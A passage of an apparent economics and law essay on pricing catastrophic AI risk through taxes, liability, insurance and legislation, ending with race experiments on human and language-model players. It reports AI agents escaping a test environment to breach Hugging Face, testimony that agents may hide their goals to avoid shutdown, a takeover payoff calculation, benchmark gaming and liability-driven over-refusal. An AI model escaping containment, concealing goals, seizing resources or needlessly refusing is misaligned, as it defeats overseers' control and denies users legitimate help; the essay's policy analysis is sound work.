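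The government could base the tax on a weighted average of its estimates, but the result would depend mostly on the weight it gives the highest one. If it gives the 1-in-10,000 estimate a 50% weight and the one-in-a-million estimate the rest, the tax is about $4 trillion. If it gives the higher estimate a 5% weight, the tax is about $480 billion. There are no past cases to settle what that weight should be.

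Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" (2009), which he developed for climate change, is a more extreme version of this problem. With γ at 2 again, each tenfold cut in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold cut is 1,000 times less likely than the last, the worst disasters add little to the expected value of protection. If each is only 20 times less likely, each adds five times as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that a lack of data alone can produce the second case. People with little data cannot rule out a much wider spread of outcomes than they have seen, so their estimated probabilities fall slowly as the disasters get worse.

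William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. The probability of worse outcomes must fall slowly enough, and welfare must drop without limit as consumption approaches zero. The result would also imply paying almost anything to avoid a minute chance of catastrophe, and nobody pays that much to prevent asteroid strikes. Robert Pindyck added that once the loss has a limit, the case for action may be strong even if the worst outcomes are very unlikely. Weitzman agreed that there must be some limit, but replied that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets it.

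The critics are right that the tax need not be infinite. Jones counts death as zero welfare, so each person loses only the rest of her life in an extinction. But a tax that could be $800 million or $8 trillion is not much use as a price, which is one reason to consider limits on risky activity instead.

### People who would never be born

An epidemic certain to kill 80 million people has the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion, so the value of a statistical life implies the same price for both. Jones notes that many people instinctively treat them differently. Humanity could recover from the epidemic. In a speech reported in *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026), the Australian economist and minister Andrew Leigh said that extinction differs from other economic losses because there is "no rebound, no catch-up growth".

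Future people cannot take part in a Coasean bargain, and nobody can compensate them. The Kaldor-Hicks test is also hard to apply to them, because if humanity dies out they never exist, and it is unclear whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Others count every good life that would have been lived as part of the loss.

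Counting future generations greatly increases these sums. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each life at twice the remaining life of an average American, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Adding a hundred such generations to the example above would raise the tax on a one-in-a-million risk from $80 billion to about $16 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley argue that this reasoning goes too far, since it would require people now alive to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, which a democratic government cannot ask of them. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only present people, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument supports a larger safety budget, but if the loss to future people counts, a tax that leaves it out still charges the developer too little.

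Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the risk worth accepting. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%. This is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for as long as the world lasts. In another example, he fixes births at a million a year for 10,000 years. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million, and the acceptable risk approaches 50%. This result follows from adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so people who reject that method have no reason to accept the result.

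### Losing control and staying alive

Growiec and Prettner count outcomes in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse situation as existential catastrophes. They treat an AI takeover as irreversible because AI capabilities would grow much faster than human ones.

Suppose that after an AI takeover everyone stays alive and incomes triple, but nobody can ever again change how society is run. A loss estimate based on the value of a statistical life would be zero, because nobody has died, and GDP would rise sharply. To tax the risk, a government would have to decide what fraction of a life's value people lose when they lose control. If the fraction is half, the takeover costs half as much as extinction. If the AI systems kept people alive in misery, the takeover could cost more than extinction.

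No market reveals that fraction. Workers sell some control over their time, but they can resign, so their wages are little guide to what they would want for giving up control permanently. Markets don't reveal the probability either, because a bet on extinction can never pay out. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with about 8 percentage points of that from AI. They add that the figure is probably too low, since forecasters lose nothing by predicting survival. A contract could pay survivors after a permanent loss of control, but only if the AI systems were willing to enforce it.

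The economist Joshua Gans draws some comfort from AI's market value. He argues that people value AI too much to slow it down, and for the same reason would be unlikely to threaten a superintelligent AI, which would then have no need to kill them in self-defence. But in Growiec and Prettner's account, conflict can arise over energy and raw materials even if no one threatens the AI. A high market value shows that buyers expect to benefit from AI while they control it.

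### Which AI harms a tax can reach

Faivre and Cen think taxes work best where the government can measure the harmful activity, as it can with the electricity and water that data centres use. They regard privacy violations and discrimination as poor candidates for taxes, partly because a price implies that some violations are acceptable if the company pays.

Faivre and Cen class catastrophic risk as a potential externality. Developers keep the gains from advanced AI while the risk falls on society and future generations, and even if no disaster happens, people still live with fear and have to take precautions. But Faivre and Cen call the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative. For risks from the largest models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits. Such a tax would reach the companies that gain most, but it would apply the same rate to safe and reckless profits, so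 it would not correct the incentive to take risks.

It could still pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards. Companies and other agencies also spend money on safety, but Jones's 1% of GDP is more than 5,000 times that $55 million.

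### Taxing chips or computing power

Nobody can measure the danger directly, so a government might tax something associated with it. Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the money on safety research. Chips are physical and expensive, which makes them easier to count than algorithms.

A tax on computing power has the same problem as the tax on bananas in CORE Econ's example, which gives growers no reason to switch to a safer pesticide. Suppose two labs each use 100 units of computing power. One uses 30 units to test its models for safety, and the other uses all 100 to make its models more capable. With a tax of 5 per unit, each lab pays 500. The first lab can save 150 by dropping its tests, and the second gets no tax reduction for starting any. The tax also applies the same rate to a model that reads medical scans and an agent that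 breaks into servers.

A tax discount for safety work would help if officials could recognise such work. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much. Taxing only models above a certain size gives companies a reason to build models just below it. A tax on purchases of computing power would encourage large companies to build their own data centres, and a national tax would encourage them to move abroad.

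Chips are also becoming a worse measure of what AI can do. Clark summarises economists' estimates that American AI computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,270% in 2025. If capacity roughly tripled while output grew about 24-fold, each unit of capacity produced about eight times as much as a year earlier. A fixed tax per chip would have lost most of its value in one year relative to what the chips could produce.

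Even a tax that slowed everyone down might not make AI safer, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, cutting firms' resources can increase the danger when there are few competitors.

The revenue would be useful but limited. The economists Clark cites estimate American spending on AI computing at $219 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. The tax would have to exceed 140% of the price of computing to fund Jones's minimum alone, even if companies bought as much computing as before.

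## Liability and insurance when damages cannot be paid

A government has to estimate the danger of AI in advance to tax its risk. Liability avoids this because a court measures harm after it happens and the developer works out beforehand what it might owe, but the court can collect only what the developer owns.

### A developer worth less than the harm

Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a system that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. A court can take at most the whole company, so the developer's expected liability is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would save society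 $5 billion but save the developer only $500 million, so the developer leaves it out.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so harm beyond that amount does not increase what it pays. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would go bankrupt in either disaster, so if it is liable for any harm it causes, it will choose the more profitable release.

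After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages, and the developer would pay nothing. If people survived but had permanently lost control, courts might still operate, but the developer might have no assets left for them to seize. The damages it can expect to pay for these outcomes are therefore close to zero, whatever the law provides.

A company that already owes more than it can pay may become more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to lose a $150 billion lawsuit. If it does nothing, its owners end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a product with a 40% chance of earning $100 billion and a 60% chance of doing another $200 billion of harm. The owners would have $50 billion left if the product succeeded and would lose nothing more if it failed. They therefore gain by trying, even though the expected harm is three times the expected earnings. Ramakrishnan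 warns that a developer in this position might race faster towards superhuman AI.

### Strict liability against negligence

Being judgment-proof matters less under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing and keeps the whole company. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table lists the expected costs in millions of dollars.

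| Safety regime | Price | Risk | Price plus expected harm to everyone | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence (court requires "advanced") | Developer's cost, negligence (court requires "comprehensive") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

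Society does best with the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it 60 in total. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if the court requires it, because that costs only 50. This supports Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, but a stricter standard can reduce care. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts that it will lose everything in a disaster.

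### Charging for the worst case in smaller cases

Courts can never collect damages for the worst outcome, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they make developers pay for the risk of it instead. When conduct that creates such a risk causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, but Weil would allow them without either.

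Suppose a developer worth $100 billion deploys an AI agent that has a 10% chance of causing a survivable incident with $200 million of harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million from the incident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. Under ordinary liability, the developer's expected payment covers the full $20 million for the incident, but only 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million for the catastrophe, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. This leaves $990 million of expected harm uncovered. If a court adds punitive damages of $990 million/0.1 = $9.9 billion in the survivable case, the developer's expected payment rises to $1.02 billion, which equals the total expected harm.

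A safeguard that costs $300 million and halves both risks now saves the developer $510 million, so the developer pays for it. Under ordinary liability, the safeguard would have saved the developer $15 million.

The method fails when the uncharged risk is too large. In this example, a court could collect at most $100 billion in the survivable case, which has a 10% chance of happening, so the developer's expected payment can't exceed about $10 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, that covers an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 8 million. Above that level, the developer can't pay the full punitive damages and is judgment-proof again. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

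The punitive damages in the example also face a constitutional obstacle. They are almost 50 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the loss or more would satisfy due process. The Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that could have happened, which gives Weil's approach some support. But a judge who accepted that comparison would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, an estimate that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

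### Catastrophes without near misses

Weil's proposal depends on smaller, similar failures happening before the worst case. This is plausible for some failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped a test environment, and a more dangerous system might escape in a similar way. A large damages award after such a breach would give every developer a reason to improve containment.

A sudden loss of control would leave courts no earlier harm to rule on, because the first serious failure would also be the last. A hidden loss of control could be worse, because a system that behaved well until people could no longer stop it would produce no lawsuits before then. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that highly capable agents might conceal their goals to avoid being shut down. He warned that they could become "competent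 schemers", according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

Suppose half the risk of catastrophe comes from agents that misbehave openly and half from systems that hide their aims. A court could charge the developer for the entire $1 billion of expected harm through damages for visible incidents, so that its expected liability matched the expected harm. But the developer could reduce that liability only by preventing visible incidents, so it would have no reason to spend anything on detecting concealment. It might even buy a patch that stopped minor misbehaviour but didn't reduce the larger danger. In the example, that patch would save the developer about $1 billion while preventing only $20 million of harm. A court could limit the damages to incidents whose causes also drive the catastrophe risk, but it would need to know which incidents those are.

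Lawsuits are also slow. A slow lawsuit can still deter a developer, but only if the developer expects the verdict to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 50% (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A developer that shares this view may expect that, by the time a case filed now reaches judgment, either it will be too rich to care about the verdict or courts will no longer exist.

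### Weil's dispute with Ramakrishnan

Weil wants strict liability as well as punitive damages. According to Ramakrishnan, he argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A negligence claim then fails because there was no reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, even though releasing the system may have been a mistake.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. Judges have held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was unforeseeable. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. These cases are good evidence about lawsuits over today's chatbots, but a developer facing a trillion-dollar claim might try the unforeseeability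 argument, which nobody has needed so far.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about benefits to outsiders. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, but the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a user asks for code that is almost certainly for a legitimate purpose but could help an attacker. A developer that would have to pay for any attack has reason to make the model refuse, even when helping would be better for society. Weil proposes subsidising AI development that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse this request. A subsidy targeted finely enough to change it would take considerable expertise to run, and he thinks legislators are unlikely to enact one.

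Neither rule solves the problem of evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. Ramakrishnan adds that liability gives developers a reason to maintain this secrecy, since a careful study of a model's dangers can become a plaintiff's best evidence. Liability may even encourage developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because victims will then struggle to prove which model an attacker used. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or disclose them, but doubts that changing liability rules alone would be enough.

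### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise leave with the victims. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models. The insurance would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain would be liable.

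Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a liability cap can increase what victims collect if developers must insure themselves up to it. If a developer worth $100 billion must insure itself up to a cap of $200 billion, victims can collect twice as much as before. Trout argues that a much higher cap would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful, and that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums if there were no cap.

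Insurance could also help when a developer doesn't know how large the risk is, a problem that damages alone do not correct. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and an insurer thinks the chance is 1%. The developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, but the insurer will charge it at least $1 billion now. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, much as the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. A premium based on the insurer's estimate counteracts this if that estimate is better than the developer's. Insurers would have no accident records to work from, so Trout expects them to model how accidents could happen and to inspect developers.

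The precedent is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $15.5 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe only a possible surcharge for legal costs, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

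Because every nuclear operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. According to Trout, the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares what it learns. In one case it told a company's board about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Three AI developers that split the cost of any accident equally would also have reason to watch one another. But each would then pay only a third of the damage from its own mistakes, which would weaken its incentive to prevent them.

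The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other respects. A reactor accident happens in one place, but copies of a faulty model may fail in thousands of places at once. The entire nuclear pool would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss. An insurer that doesn't expect to survive human extinction also has no reason to include that risk in its premium. Trout accepts this limit and confines the proposal to insurable disasters.

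For the rest, Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. The fee would work much like a Pigouvian tax. Developers would pay it before any harm occurs, but setting it requires the same difficult estimate of the danger.

### What insurers have been willing to cover

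In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

Other companies have started to sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a combination of insurance and audits for AI agents. These products suit a company whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, but they are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

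The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure lower. Trout's illustrative cap of $200 billion is more than 600 times as large. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake. Insurers spread risk by covering customers who are unlikely to suffer losses together, and a widely used model makes simultaneous losses more likely.

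A government could still require insurance that insurers don't yet sell. If none offered it at any price, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that result, but a legislature should choose it openly.

### Existing law and the bills of 2025 and 2026

People harmed by AI in the United States mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. Courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product, according to Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead.

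The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for disasters, defined to include events that cause at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, sets similar thresholds but would limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect them from lawsuits over such disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

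Several federal proposals deal with smaller harms. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) presents the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy followed it in autumn 2026 with a bill on hacking by AI agents; 葉 sets out the bill's terms. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

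| Measure | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability to AI systems | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Limit lawsuits over large-scale harm | State bill, with OpenAI's support by April 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Impose strict liability for disasters | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers liable for hacking if they knew or should have known their agents could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced by Hawley and Murphy, September 2026 |
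| CLAIM Act | Make third-party lawsuits easier | House draft, October 2026 |

The European Union has gone further, with strict product liability rules that also cover software and start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The model bill has the weakness Shavell identified. It declares that AI can cause harm too large for victims to absorb or insure against, but it doesn't require developers to hold insurance or enough assets to pay. It would work best on disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer is worth. That range is useful because the largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the harm from a permanent loss of control would far exceed it.

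### Whether liability can replace regulation

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. The investor David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, welcomed the idea of companies pausing but objected to new rules. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability".

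There is a reasonable case for relying on lawsuits, because regulators know less than developers do and companies may influence the rules to keep out competitors. Hawley similarly said at a 2023 Senate hearing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at that hearing, answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps. He repeats the argument against Sacks in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). He points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and he sees no reason for AI to be different. He agrees with Hawley, who by then wanted both liability and regulation, that AI companies should pay for the damage they do.

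In July, the law professor Keith Porcaro had made a narrower case for liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however carefully people do it. American law imposes strict liability on such "ultrahazardous" activities. Porcaro admits that courts have usually applied this rule to injuries and property damage, so it may not cover stolen data. Ramakrishnan sees further obstacles, since courts rarely apply the rule to people who merely sell a dangerous item or to activities in common use. Porcaro concedes that his proposal doesn't "soothe angst about existential risk".

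At the 30 September hearing, which Hawley chaired, the law professor Paul Ohm said hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He proposed letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue under federal law, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel put more weight on staying ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

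The breach of Hugging Face shows why Marcus has the stronger argument. Product liability generally applies to things that companies sell or distribute, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability can't cover this kind of harm, although negligence can. Sacks's preferred remedy would therefore probably not have covered the most serious incident of the summer.

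In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and that rules that apply before harm occurs were now urgently needed.

### Reaching the AI system itself

All these forms of liability work by influencing what people do. A developer that expects to pay may test its system more thoroughly or decide not to release it. Once the system is beyond control, the developer may want to stop it but be unable to. A lawsuit can then transfer money between people, but it gives the system no reason to behave differently.

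In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs. They argue that a system without rights has little to gain from peace, because people can switch it off or alter it whenever they like. People know this and have reason to act first, so each side may attack because it expects the other to.

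Suppose an AI system could try to seize resources worth 100 to it, with a 60% chance of success and destruction if it fails. The attempt has an expected value of 60, so the system would attack if peace offered it nothing. If it could instead trade with people and keep earnings worth 8 a year for ten years, peace would be worth 80 and it would have reason to cooperate. A court could also take those earnings away if the system broke the rules.

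The incentive depends on people staying strong enough to enforce the bargain and useful enough to trade with. If the system's chance of seizing the resources rises to 90%, trying to seize them is worth more than trading. The proposal may therefore restrain moderately powerful systems better than the ones people fear most. A system might also want something that no trade could provide.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the opposite position. Under it, an AI model could not own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit, and responsibility would stay with the companies that built it. This is sensible because a developer might otherwise shift the blame for a disaster onto an AI system that owned almost nothing, leaving the victims with a judgment-proof defendant again.

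## Laboratory experiments on risk-taking in races and shared losses

A tax, a damages award and a developer's own exposure to disaster can make the developer more careful only if people take less risk when they stand to lose more. Researchers can test this with games played for small sums of money. Most players are students and online volunteers, so the results are evidence about people in general, and AI developers may behave differently.

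### A race in which only the winner can lose

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other participant. They earned £2 for taking part, plus a bonus that depended on how the game went.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also pays more straight away: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chooses Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chooses Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has taken the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

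The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything she earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which she chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and she chose Unsafe half the time, the chance is 30%. The loser keeps her small earnings from each round and faces no risk of a setback, however often she chose Unsafe.

Each participant faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives a player's expected earnings in units for some simple strategies, followed by how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

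| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn about a ninth of what two Safe players earn, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and found no detectable difference.

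Unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common at 10% than at the higher levels, a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation. This result is less secure because the researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The gap was no longer statistically significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

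### Own exposure as a deterrent

These results bear on the argument that developers will be careful because a disaster would hurt them too. Only the risk-taker can suffer the setback, so the danger involves no externality and assumption 1 fails by design. Most of the other assumptions hold in the game, since players know the odds, survive, and lose only money. The game therefore tests assumption 4, that the decision-maker responds to cost, and players responded weakly at best.

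Some Unsafe play was sensible. The 90% is a maximum, and a player who chooses Unsafe in only one of nine rounds faces a 10% risk. That one round beats a rival who always plays Safe, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. But people chose Unsafe much more than once. A winner who chose it at the average rate would have faced a setback risk of 6% in the first version, 33% in the second and 51% in the third. People chose Unsafe no less often in the third version than in the second, even though the risk from the same behaviour was about 50% higher.

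Theory predicts a much sharper response to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. At 90% they start Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that an evolutionary version, in which more profitable strategies spread through a population, predicts Unsafe rates of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at those three risk levels. People chose Unsafe less often than predicted when the risk was low and far more often when it was high. The evolutionary model fits their choices best when its players hardly respond to payoffs.

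The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if her rival had just done so. Her willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict her choices. The rival's influence fits race models in which restraint depends on what each competitor expects of the other, such as those of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regressions, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices after both players had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after finding nothing in their planned tests, and they present them as associations, not causes.

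The game also differs from a permanent loss of control. A player can escape the danger completely by playing Safe or by losing, whereas the follower in Tan's race cannot escape it. Players' own exposure to the danger therefore had a better chance of deterring them in this experiment, but it still had little effect. However, someone who gambles with a £2 prize may be far more careful with her life. The experiment also does not test assumption 5, because players saw their odds on a screen and real developers do not.

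### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues put seven language models into this game in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time.

The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lowest risk, then 72% and 54% as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. At those two levels, its choices were close to the evolutionary model's predictions and quite unlike people's choices.

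People varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was nearly the same as people's, but its mix of behaviour was different. A simulated race between copies of one model would therefore be a poor forecast of a race between companies.

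When a model's instructions described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse, its Unsafe rate rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. If a company let a model make such decisions, the model's behaviour might depend more on how the company described the job than on the danger.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Stronger models may do much better, but a low Unsafe rate alone doesn't show that a model has weighed the risk.

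### Groups that lose their savings together

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied a game in which each player's contribution helps protect the whole group, whereas a player's caution in the race experiment protects only herself. Thirty groups of six students played, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

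An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps €40 but will probably lose it when the risk is high.

| Risk if the group falls short | Left if everyone gives €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People here responded to the danger in the direction that theory predicts. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show that reaching the target can be an equilibrium only when the risk is at least 50%. But giving nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below 100%. Half the groups facing a 90% risk failed, although success would have left them with five times as much on average. With only ten groups, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, but it is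 not close to zero.

The failures have the same logic as Tan's cancellation result. At a risk of 90%, a player who is sure her group will miss the target expects to keep 10% of whatever she has left, which is €4 if she has given nothing and €2 if she has given €20. She is better off giving nothing, and that remains true if the risk rises to 99%, though both amounts shrink. If she thinks her €20 will complete the target, she pays, because she then keeps €20 for certain instead of an expected €4. The size of the danger therefore matters only to players who think their own contribution might decide whether the group reaches the target. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

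This game tests assumption 1 more directly than the race does, because each contribution benefits five other people as well as the giver. It also tests assumption 4. Neither game tests assumption 3, because all the participants survive.

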